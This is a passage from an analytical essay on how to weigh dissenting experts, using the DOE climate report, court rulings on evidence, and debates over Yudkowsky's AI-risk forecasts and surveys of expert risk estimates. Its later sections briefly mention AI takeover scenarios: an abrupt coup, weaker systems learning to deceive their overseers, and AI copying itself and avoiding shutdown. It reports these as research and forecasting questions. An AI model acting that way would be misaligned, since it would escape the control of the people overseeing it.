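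Dessler and Kopp agree that the number of hurricanes reaching land shows no trend, and add that scientists did not expect one. They also agree that carbon dioxide by itself can raise crop yields. Curry concludes from their long discussion of plant growth that none of the authors' statements on the subject is incorrect. She may be right about each statement, but the EPA had to decide whether greenhouse gases do harm on balance, so it also needed to know how heat and drought affect crops.

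Curry accepted some of the criticism. She drafted a new paragraph on tornadoes, cut several sentences about the sun and wrote a subsection on how strong, wet and large hurricanes are. She argues that hurricane records are too short and patchy, and natural variation too large, to be confident about trends. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., whose work the authors cite, makes a broader complaint in *Science is Not Team Sport*. He objects to the reviewers' statement that a lack of statistically significant trends does not mean that nothing is changing. He replies that it means exactly that, because the IPCC defines a change in climate as one that researchers can identify.

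The reviewers have the stronger argument. A definition can settle what the IPCC should report as detected, but failing to detect a change, like failing to find a serotonin abnormality, doesn't rule out a small one. But the possibility of an undetected change isn't evidence that there is one, so the reviewers need other support, such as the physics of warm air holding more water.

The same question comes up over sea level. The five authors write that US tide gauges "in aggregate show no obvious acceleration". Dessler and Kopp say that the five offer no statistical test and that the gauges of the contiguous US do show acceleration when combined. The global rate of sea level rise increased from 0.08 inches a year in 1992 to 0.18 in 2024. Curry answers with a newer paper that found no significant acceleration at about 95% of suitable locations.

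But that paper tested the locations separately. Suppose sea level is accelerating at every gauge, by half the standard error of a single gauge's measurement. The usual test would find nothing significant at about 92% of gauges. Yet the average of 100 independent gauges would have a standard error one-tenth as large, so the acceleration would be five standard errors from zero. Real gauges are not independent, because neighbouring ones share the same ocean currents and winds, so combining them helps less. Even so, Curry's 95% doesn't show whether sea level is accelerating across the gauges as a group.

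Burgess thinks the authors are right that estimates of the economic damage from warming are more uncertain than people often admit. But he adds that "uncertainty cuts both ways", since the damage could also be worse than expected. Dessler and Kopp similarly complain that the authors concentrate on the few studies with low estimates and ignore a larger number with high ones. A reader could test this by checking which estimates in a published list the authors discuss.

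### A list of errors is not a random sample

The website Carbon Brief published what it called "more than 100 false or misleading claims" in the report, according to a citation in Public Citizen's *Technical Comment Response to DOE CWG Report* (2025). Curry says Carbon Brief compiled them by emailing everyone whose work the report cited, along with about 100 other scientists, and asking whether the report used their work to make false or misleading statements. By her count, 56 scientists sent 100 comments, and one scientist wrote about a third of the comments.

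This is a good way to find errors but a poor way to estimate how common they are. People with a complaint are more likely to answer, and a scientist like Burgess, who thought the authors had cited him accurately, had nothing to add to the list. We also need to know how many claims the report makes. If each of its 141 pages contains ten claims, 100 errors would be about 7% of the total, but if the whole report makes only 300 claims, they would be 33%.

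We also can't use a list of errors compiled by an author's opponents to test for bias. Opponents have little reason to report mistakes that weaken the author's case, so nearly all the errors they list will favor it, even if the author's mistakes were evenly balanced. The errors that 85 specialists found by searching for them are weak evidence of how common errors are in the passages they passed over, although Dessler and Kopp call the problems they found "the tip of the iceberg". Dessler and Kopp also acknowledge that they must have made errors themselves, because they had only 30 days.

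The list can still prove that particular claims are wrong, and one error is enough to invalidate a conclusion that depends on it. The list also makes a random check much quicker, because the review follows the order of the report's chapters and the Carbon Brief comments are in a single searchable file. A reader can first pick ten claims at random from the report, then look up what the critics say about each and how the authors reply. The reader then benefits from the critics' expertise without letting them choose which claims to check.

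Opponents can also quote selectively. During a lawsuit over the report, the authors' emails became public, and a newsletter quoted McKitrick as writing of extreme weather that he wanted to "hold the readers' faces in it until their limbs stop twitching". McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, says that "it" meant 12 pages of extracts from the IPCC's own reports. He thought readers would be less alarmed after seeing the extracts. If so, the newsletter quoted him accurately but misrepresented what he meant.

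### What happened after publication

In September 2025 a National Academies committee concluded in *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* that the 2009 finding "was accurate" and that the evidence for it had become stronger. Dessler and Kopp quote the passage on the website for their review. The committee's conclusion is better evidence than the review, because Dessler and Kopp's contributors came together to answer the five authors, while the committee was assessing the science behind the finding.

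Two environmental groups sued the Department of Energy under a law that requires federal advisory committees to work in public. The department told the court it had disbanded the authors' group on 3 September. Schmidt, who writes on RealClimate under his first name, took this to mean that the department was also withdrawing the report (Gavin (2025), in *DOE CWG Report “Moot”?*). McKitrick says the group was never asked for policy advice, but the judge decided the law applied to it. According to McKitrick, court conditions now prevent the group from answering the comments or publishing a revised version. The ruling was about how the department set up the group, so it isn't evidence about whether the report is accurate.

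The EPA finalised the repeal on 12 February 2026. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* explains that the agency mainly argued that the Clean Air Act does not allow it to regulate vehicles to address global climate change. McKitrick reports that the agency stated in a footnote to the final rule that it did not rely on his group's report. The repeal is therefore not evidence that the report persuaded anyone, and a court could overturn the repeal without considering the science.

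Health and environmental groups, 24 states and many cities and counties are challenging the repeal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) is somewhat sympathetic to the agency's reading of the law but gives it little chance, because the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2007. In mid-August the court had still not scheduled the main arguments (Watts Up With That?, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026). On 5 October, judges refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young people pursue their challenge (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026).

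The dispute over scenarios has also reached policy. In August 2026 the White House invited comments on an amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment, the government's 2023 report on climate change in the US. The Western Journal's *Fantasy Climate Models Effectively Denied Energy to the Poor* supports the amendment, saying it would stop federal agencies from basing policy on the most extreme projections. In Climate.us's *Climate experts respond to the government's plan to amend the Fifth National* (2026), experts question whether the amendment is necessary or objective. It is reasonable to stop treating RCP8.5 as the expected future, but planners of dams and sea walls still need to know about unlikely outcomes.

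Scientists have continued to criticise the report. RealClimate cites a 2026 paper in *Earth's Future* in which Benjamin Santer and four colleagues, including Dessler, accuse the report's authors of misrepresenting the evidence that humans have changed the climate. In *The Fix Is Still In*, Dessler (2026) wrote in November that one of the report's authors had told him a revised version existed. He argues that nobody should trust the authors to judge their own replies to critics. Scientific journals have an editor who decides whether authors have answered the reviewers, and the IPCC appoints review editors to do the same for each chapter.

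Curry's first response is a good argument for such an editor. On the day the review came out, she skimmed it and decided not to change any of the report's conclusions. McKitrick defends the group's process as more open than the IPCC's, because the IPCC keeps its drafts and reviewers' comments confidential until publication. Openness lets outsiders see the criticism but doesn't force the authors to answer it.

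### Choosing between experts

Most readers will never check even ten claims, and have to decide which experts to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what independent judges think of the experts, including the qualifications they have awarded them
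- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman warns that a layperson may not understand the arguments well enough to judge them directly. But a layperson can often notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other just repeats a claim. Goldman also argues that extra supporters count for little if they would have agreed with their leader whatever he said. Track records are useful because a layperson can sometimes check a prediction without being able to make it. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

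Elizabeth Anderson's tests overlap with Goldman's. As Cormick and Edelsztein set them out, she asks whether people are experts in the relevant field, whether they are honest, and whether they respond to evidence and arguments against their views. She ranks expertise on an eight-step scale from laypeople to the leaders of a field. Her signs of dishonesty include plagiarism and presenting evidence selectively. Her example of failing to respond is someone who denies that any fossils link one species to another, is given a detailed list of whale ancestors, and repeats the denial.

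Neil Levy objects that ordinary people know universities also chase funding and reviewers have their own interests, so credentials are an imperfect sign of expertise. Cormick and Edelsztein reply that credentials may not prove expertise, but someone without any relevant training is still unlikely to be an expert. Friedman adds that it takes expertise to recognise a crackpot theory. Cormick and Edelsztein answer that most people know enough about, for example, how AIDS spreads to recognise some crackpot theories.

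Credentials can't settle the dispute over the Department of Energy report. Christy and Spencer would rank near the top of Anderson's scale for measuring temperatures by satellite, and Curry has published 192 papers on the atmosphere and climate. But the report's five authors also wrote about sea level, crops, deaths and economics, and no group of five has specialists in all of these. Their credentials are a reason to trust the temperature chapters more than the others. However, Dessler and Kopp found that more than a quarter of the citations in two chapters were to the authors' own work. Self-citation is not an error, but a reader choosing which claims to check should include extra ones from those two chapters.

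Christy and Spencer's track record is mixed. Their satellite temperature record was an achievement, and for years sceptics cited it because it showed little warming. In 2005 Carl Mears and Frank Wentz found that its correction for the drift of the satellites' orbits had the wrong sign. Christy and Spencer accepted this, and fixing the error raised their warming trend. The mistake was serious and counts slightly against them on accuracy, but accepting the correction counts in their favour on Anderson's test of responsiveness.

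The number of experts on each side is the best evidence here, but comparing 85 with five is not enough, because the 85 volunteered to criticise the report and we would expect them to agree with one another. The National Academies and the IPCC also disagree with the five authors about the overall danger, and their disagreement is stronger evidence because they use many more specialists and have outsiders review their drafts. A layperson should therefore be fairly confident that the report's main conclusion is wrong, while accepting what it says about the highest emission scenario.

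### Thirty-eight contrarian papers

A pattern of omissions may be hard to see in one paper but clear across several. In *Learning from mistakes in climate research* (2016), Rasmus Benestad and colleagues tried to replicate 38 papers that disputed the mainstream view of climate change. They wrote software to repeat the analyses and test whether the results held when the methods or data were changed.

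Benestad's team found mistakes in the papers they examined, most commonly ignoring data or earlier work that didn't fit the conclusion. For example, Ole Humlum and colleagues matched a combination of natural cycles to the past 4,000 years of temperatures from a Greenland ice core, then used those cycles to forecast the climate. The ice core goes back much further, and Benestad's team found that the cycles did not fit the older data. A reader who checked only the published 4,000 years would have seen a good match. Other papers used unsuitable statistics, got the physics wrong, or assumed that if the sun affects the climate then greenhouse gases don't.

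Benestad's team did not pick the 38 papers at random or run the same tests on a matching set of mainstream papers. We therefore can't use their study to estimate the error rate in contrarian papers, or how much higher it is than in the rest of the literature. The study is useful because other people can rerun its replications and because it shows which omissions to look for.

### Weighing studies singly or together

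American courts have argued over whether a judge should assess each study separately or all of them together. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, developed lung cancer after years of working with transformer fluid that contained polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of toxic industrial chemicals. He had also smoked. His experts cited studies of mice and of workers in other countries to argue that PCBs had helped cause his cancer.

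In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a trial judge had been entitled to exclude expert opinion about PCBs, because a court may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and an expert's opinion. The judge had gone through the studies one at a time and found each too weak. The mice were infants injected with huge doses, one group of workers had not demonstrably handled PCBs at all, and the researchers who studied another group had declined to blame PCBs for the deaths. Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed in part. He thought it was not unscientific to weigh all the studies together, as the EPA does when it assesses a chemical.

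The philosopher Susan Haack took Stevens's side in *Proving Causation* (2008), arguing that several pieces of evidence can jointly support a conclusion better than any one of them alone, much as crossing entries in a crossword support one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge gives a causal claim a prior probability of 10%, and that the results of each of four independent studies are twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Any one study raises the claim's probability to only 18%, short of the "more likely than not" that a civil case requires. Together, the four multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability to 64%. A judge who dismissed each study as too weak on its own would wrongly reject the claim.

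In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), a federal appeals court took a view close to Haack's. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, had developed a rare leukaemia after working with products that contained benzene. The disease was too rare for a large study, so his expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, combined evidence about how benzene damages cells with studies of related leukaemias. The trial judge had rejected each type of evidence separately, and the appeals court ruled that this was a mistake. Milward still lost in 2016, when the same court upheld the exclusion of another expert, who was meant to show that benzene had caused Milward's own illness.

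Haack's argument depends on the studies really supporting one another. If all four in the example shared the same flaw, together they would provide little more evidence than one, and the claim's probability would stay near 18%. An expert could also make a false claim look probable by picking the four most favourable studies out of twenty, and the judge would need to see the other sixteen to detect this.

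## Whether to use a dissenter for ideas, for probabilities or for decisions

A reader can learn from a dissenter without accepting the dissenter's conclusion. In 1955, a physicist looking for a new research problem would have done well to read Fred Hoyle, but not to take his word for how likely the steady-state theory was to be true. People also ask dissenters what to do, which takes a third kind of judgment.

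### A box that produces hypotheses

In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) imagines a box that produces a scientific hypothesis at the press of a button. Half the hypotheses are false, and the other half are as important as relativity. He thinks the box would quickly become the most valuable object in the world, because good ideas are much rarer than people who can test them. He guesses this would hold even if only 1% of the hypotheses were true.

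Alexander thinks we should treat original thinkers like the box. Isaac Newton explained gravity and also spent years looking for codes in the Bible. Alexander thinks both came from an unusual sensitivity to patterns, and that physicists could use the theory of gravity while ignoring the codes. So he would read someone who has one good original idea, even if they also have 99 stupid ones, rather than rule them out for a single bad idea. He calls this positive selection, a term he takes from Alyssa Vance.

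He cautions that ninety-nine stupid ideas should make us suspect a hidden flaw in the hundredth and make us less willing to spend time on the person's other ideas. He also says that beginners should read a textbook instead, and that people who don't trust themselves to notice errors should read someone reliably conventional.

This last limit matters a lot. Suppose every true hypothesis passes a test. The table shows what share of the hypotheses that pass are true, depending on how often false ones pass.

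| True hypotheses from the box | If 1% of false ones pass | If 20% of false ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 83% |
| 10% | 92% | 36% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.5% |

A physicist with a good laboratory may be in the middle column, but someone reading about nutrition in the evening is probably in the right-hand column or worse. The effort of testing matters too. If one hypothesis in a thousand is true and each takes a researcher a year to test, finding a true one takes about a thousand years of work. That would be well worth it for relativity, but far too much for a slightly better diet.

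### When people recommend the box to others

Unlike a box, a person also argues for their hypotheses. Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that teaches rationality, raised this problem in a February 2019 comment on Alexander's essay. She used to make Alexander's argument herself, and had encouraged people to keep listening to a man who had good new ideas but whose arguments were often bad. She regretted not warning them about the bad arguments.

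Salamon objected that a research community has to take some conclusions for granted to build on them. It therefore needs to know whose agreement counts, and openly rejecting bad reasoning helps it find out. She also argued that a manipulative person can mislead even someone who only wants new ideas, sometimes for years, and that a group whose members warn each other is better at spotting manipulation than one listener trying to notice every trick alone. She still thought that having some wrong hypotheses was no reason to rule out an honest person as a source of ideas.

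(Salamon later took a more favourable view of the man and regretted that others had cited her comment as a denunciation. Her change of mind was about him rather than about the general argument.)

Alexander mostly agreed. He had been thinking of books, and people are worse at filtering what a charismatic person tells them face to face. He also saw no way to give his advice only to readers who could use it safely, since gullible people don't know that they are gullible. He still thought the advice was worth publishing but wished he had added more warnings. He defended it with the example of the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom he considers wrong about basic facts of AI but who helped lead him to a book on child development that was very important to him.

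False ideas can be hard to spot in books and blogs as well. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, recalls taking several contrarian views seriously, including the economist Robin Hanson's claim that much of medicine does little for health. He would also have bet 2 to 1 that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. After reading long rebuttals, he decided an animal origin was far more plausible and put the odds against Hanson at 9 to 1 or more. He thinks provocative views spread whether or not they are true, because few people want to read a literature review concluding that education works.

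The blogger's experience is not a fair sample of contrarian claims. One commenter pointed out that a correct contrarian who argues well will persuade people, and the view then stops being contrarian. Another thought Alexander's rebuttal of Hanson misrepresented Hanson's position. But even if the blogger was wrong about one or two of these disputes, he needed other people's detailed work to reach any verdict. Alexander's argument depends on readers being able to discard bad ideas quickly, as physicists did with the Bible codes, but these readers couldn't.

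### Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the correct contrarian cluster, is better known for arguing that advanced AI will very probably kill everyone. He helped found the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he did as much as anyone to persuade people that the danger was worth studying. In April 2022 he published an essay suggesting that humanity could now hope only to "die with dignity". Two months later, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) used six examples to argue that people should be wary of relying on Yudkowsky's estimate.

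| Yudkowsky's position | Garfinkel's objection |
|---|---|
| Until at least 1999: nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default | It did not arrive |
| 2001: his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | They did not build one |
| 2008: a few programmers with new insights and little computing power could create an AI that rapidly improves itself | Progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data |
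| Early 2010s: the chance of catastrophe was about 50% | The arguments had gaps and relied on a sudden leap in AI's abilities |
| 2016: theorems about rational choice support the case for AI risk | The theorems imply little about how future AI systems will behave |
| Later writing: he seems to have a high opinion of his own forecasting | He has not publicly taken the earlier mistakes into account |

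Garfinkel considers only the first two clear-cut. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, but Garfinkel includes it because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current forecast that a new technology is about to kill everyone. The 2008 position combines several claims. The one about computing power looks wrong, but we can't infer from that whether a sufficiently advanced AI would improve itself suddenly.

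Garfinkel calls the examples "cherry-picked" and says a complete survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something. We therefore can't use the list to estimate how often Yudkowsky is wrong, just as we couldn't use the critics' list to estimate the error rate in the Department of Energy report. But the list does show that Yudkowsky has been confident and badly wrong more than once about when a dangerous technology would arrive.

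Garfinkel recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments and says that AI risk deserves extremely serious attention. But he thinks people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk more than to that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe this century was in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

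### The price of original work

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky at length, called this conclusion "transparently false". In his reply to Garfinkel he wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most other people had no such list of mistakes because they had never made big claims, and that hindsight makes it easy to forget how hard it was to come up with the arguments for AI risk. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he thought the main reason to defer to someone is to decide which ideas to take seriously, rather than to copy their probabilities.

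Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but he answered that whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight is a separate question. By 2022, the people in this discussion already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

Suppose someone makes ten bold claims, gives each a probability of 90%, and turns out to be right about five. If nobody else had thought of those five, they are an exceptional source of ideas, and Ngo's argument is a good reason not to dismiss someone like this for the five misses. But the argument doesn't justify trusting their probabilities, which were far too high. We should treat their next "90%" as something closer to 50%.

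Pioneers may even be worse than average at judging their own theories. Garfinkel suggested in a later comment that one way to be early is to become confident before the evidence and arguments justify it. Someone who doubted the pioneer's view and then moved towards it has given at least a little evidence of being open-minded. Garfinkel still thought we should usually defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal, partly because they have spent longer on the subject.

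In the same comment, he listed what he would change in the post. He would either defend or drop the claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, since he had not properly weighed the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's long experience. He would explain that his examples were the ones that came to mind after he read old papers and mailing lists. He would make clear that he was objecting to great confidence in a sudden leap, not claiming to know that none would happen. He might leave out the example about rational choice, because other researchers had pointed out a more charitable reading of it. He stood by his view that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

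### Christiano's list

In the same month, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, went through Yudkowsky's views one by one instead. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements.

He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, that this could look like an abrupt coup, and that no current plan for preventing it is likely to work without major revision. His disagreements are mostly about how confident anyone can be. For example, he accepts that humanity has to get the first critical attempt right, but thinks researchers can learn something useful from experiments and failures before then. He also thinks MIRI's failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved, because people have put so little effort into solving it overall.

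Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on much of what an ordinary reader would find shocking. Overall, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but makes assertions much stronger than his arguments support. A reader who accepts this judgment can share Yudkowsky's worry but not his near-certainty.

The count of 27 to 19 means little because the points are not independent. At least six of the disagreements depend heavily on whether AI will improve gradually. If it does, we should see weaker systems attempt harmful things before stronger ones can succeed, and researchers could use the weaker systems to help with safety. If AI improves in one sudden jump, Christiano would have to reconsider all six.

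Christiano also says he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them. Readers who can't judge these points themselves are still trusting him, but they can see exactly which points they are taking on trust. He considers Yudkowsky's record too, mentioning that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson. He complains that many of Yudkowsky's AI predictions apply only to some later time, which makes his record "impossible to assess".

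Christiano offered to forecast any question that Yudkowsky thought would favour Yudkowsky's way of thinking, and expected to do slightly better. They had already made one such pair of forecasts in late 2021, when Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of being able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems that year, just enough for gold.

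Yudkowsky did better on this one. If we take Christiano's probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast, so a reader who had thought them equally good forecasters of AI should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Epoch AI argues that the medals are weak evidence of progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. That doesn't affect the comparison much, since the two men were forecasting what AI would be able to do by 2025, not how much it would improve that summer. But this is only one result, and a forecast about mathematics is little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

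Yudkowsky also granted, in a late 2021 conversation with Ngo, that the language model GPT-3 was some evidence for a rival view close to Christiano's.

### The book and later assessments

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international ban on building superhuman AI. It became a bestseller, and public figures such as the economist Ben Bernanke praised it. Stephen Marche, reviewing it for the New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual. Neither the praise nor the insult helps a reader much in judging whether the argument works.

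Clara Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk is more useful. She objected that the book relies on AI improving itself very suddenly but hardly argues for this. Her objection is close to Garfinkel's complaint about the older arguments. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't need a sudden leap. If he is right, the old forecast about a few programmers in a basement is less relevant to the book than it seems. The philosopher William MacAskill was disappointed that the authors had not revised their views more in response to recent AI research and earlier criticism.

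Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk of extinction from AI. Yet he thinks deference to Yudkowsky was one reason people trying to reduce the risk made the serious mistake of putting too much work into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. He suggests that people should say openly when they are deferring. If ten researchers say "I think so mainly because Yudkowsky does", a listener will count one opinion instead of ten.

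Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for almost as long as Yudkowsky, disputed the praise. He argued that Yudkowsky had made strategic errors by trying to build a safe AI first without worrying enough that others would copy him, by thinking that a small team could win the race, and by writing so confidently that people deferred to him too much. Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but less good at choosing a strategy. Benson-Tilsen replied that being good at the first is strong evidence of being good at the second. It is some evidence, but the skills differ, much as finding errors differs from building theories. Choosing a strategy means weighing many considerations at once, including ones that someone else noticed.

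### When a 5% chance is enough

We can't decide whether to act on a dissenter's claim from its probability alone. Suppose a critic has a 5% chance of being right that a new policy would bring benefits worth £1 billion. If the critic is wrong, the policy brings nothing, and either way it costs £200 million. Adopting it now would lose £150 million on average:

0.05 × £1,000 million − £200 million = −£150 million

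Now suppose that a £2 million trial would settle the question. If we run the trial and adopt the policy only if the critic turns out to be right, we gain £38 million on average:

0.05 × (£1,000 million − £200 million) − £2 million = £38 million

The trial doesn't have to be perfect. If it confirms a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, a positive result raises the probability that the claim is true from 5% to about 49%, well above the 20% at which the policy starts to pay for itself. The average gain is then about £24 million. A funder can therefore reasonably pay to test many ideas they expect to be false, which is the strongest argument for treating a dissenter like Alexander's box.

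But nobody can run a trial to find out whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. Researchers can test parts of the argument, for instance by studying whether weaker systems learn to deceive their overseers, and Christiano thinks they can do this in advance. If the possible loss is large enough, a 5% chance can justify a very expensive policy. If the benefits were £100 billion instead of £1 billion, the £200 million policy would be worth adopting immediately.

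The exact probability matters more when a policy is itself dangerous. In a 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. Suppose a policy would halve the risk from AI but add 5 percentage points of risk from some equally bad disaster. Someone who puts the AI risk at 99% should support the policy, because the total risk falls to about 55%, but someone who puts it at 5% should oppose the policy, because the total rises to 7.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Garfinkel's point that people need to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

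Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point in reply to Ngo. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic would save humanity in only one case in 10,000. If the figure is below 50%, that work keeps more than half its value. (Shah had heard the 99.99% second-hand, and others guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%.)

Ngo thought such comparisons exaggerated the effect of deferring. Suppose that an organisation is useful only if Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims, to which Yudkowsky gives 90% and Ngo gives 10%. A funder could halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, give the result 30% of the weight and give Ngo's figure the rest:

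0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21

That is only about twice Ngo's own estimate, a difference that would seldom change a decision about a grant. Ngo would rather divide resources among a few coherent outlooks and let each outlook decide how to spend its share. Shah replied that the size of the shares would still matter, because cutting one from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the money. Ngo's method works reasonably well for a foundation that can fund several kinds of research at once, but it is much less help to a government that has to decide whether to ban something.

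### Whether some dissent does harm

Listening to dissenters also has drawbacks. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that some dissent can make science worse, by making scientists spend time answering useless objections and by making them afraid to work on politically sensitive subjects. They had climate science in mind, where researchers such as Michael Mann have faced threats and political investigations. The reply to the Department of Energy report gives some idea of the time involved, since it took more than 85 scientists a month.

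Biddle and Leuschner propose four conditions that together are enough to make dissent harmful:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted view would probably have severe consequences for people.
- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
- The research protects producers from the cost of needless regulation at the expense of the public's safety.
- Different people bear these two risks.

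Tobacco-funded research that used bad methods to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking would meet all four conditions. McIntyre and McKitrick's point about centring would not, because other researchers checked it and found it correct. One person can produce both useful and harmful dissent, so a reader has to apply the conditions to each piece of research separately.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has found a reliable way to identify harmful dissent. Scientists disagree about which standards apply and when breaking them matters, and some valuable dissent challenges the standards themselves. People also disagree about how to weigh economic costs against danger to the public, so a condition about unfair risks brings a political dispute into the definition of harmful dissent. De Melo-Martín and Intemann worry that attempts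 to silence or discredit dissenters will discourage useful criticism and reduce public trust in scientists. They think it would be better to make scientific institutions more trustworthy and to argue openly about the values behind a policy.

Their objection is convincing against censorship or any official list of harmful dissenters, but weaker against an individual scientist who decides not to answer the same criticism for the tenth time. Biddle and Leuschner are right that answering takes time from other work, and a scientist who has published one careful answer can refer people to it until someone brings new evidence.

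## Critics who say that estimates of AI risk are too high

An AI risk estimate is a stated probability, or a dated forecast, that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. People who study these dangers have no dominant model of them, unlike the doctors in Vienna, whose model of childbed fever Semmelweis could fault. Specialists' estimates run from well under 1% to near certainty, so a critic who calls them too high has to say which estimates, and what event they were about.

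### How far apart the estimates are

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The group emailed 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In its main question, the group asks for the probability that AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results of the 2023 round and compares them with the answers of an audience at Harvard.

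In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked a narrower question about the risk of a catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Panellists gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

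MIT researchers consulted 272 experts in late 2025, using a much lower threshold for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says this could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that the panel's highest figure was for AI that develops dangerous capabilities.

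| Who answered | Event | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same | Median about 50% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
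| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | The same | Median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| MIT panel | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% | NDTV Profit |

Some of these estimates differ because they are for different scenarios or outcomes, not because the experts disagree. The same LEAP experts gave both 2% and 10%, for different speeds of progress. The MIT panel's 21.5% could include an event that costs $100 billion and kills nobody, so someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible could accept that estimate.

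We can roughly combine the two LEAP figures. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier survey the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between 4% and 8%. This estimate mixes averages with medians, and one commenter disputes whether the experts' answers about speed were probabilities.

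Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. The researchers in the 2024 survey put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Because such similar questions produced answers 56 years apart, it would be unwise to rely on the exact size of the researchers' estimates about extinction.

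But much of the spread is real disagreement. In the 2024 survey, half the researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to bring sceptical and worried forecasters closer to agreement. The two groups started about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and hardly moved. One of the best short-term questions they found was whether, by 2030, evaluators would judge an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close the gap by only about one point.

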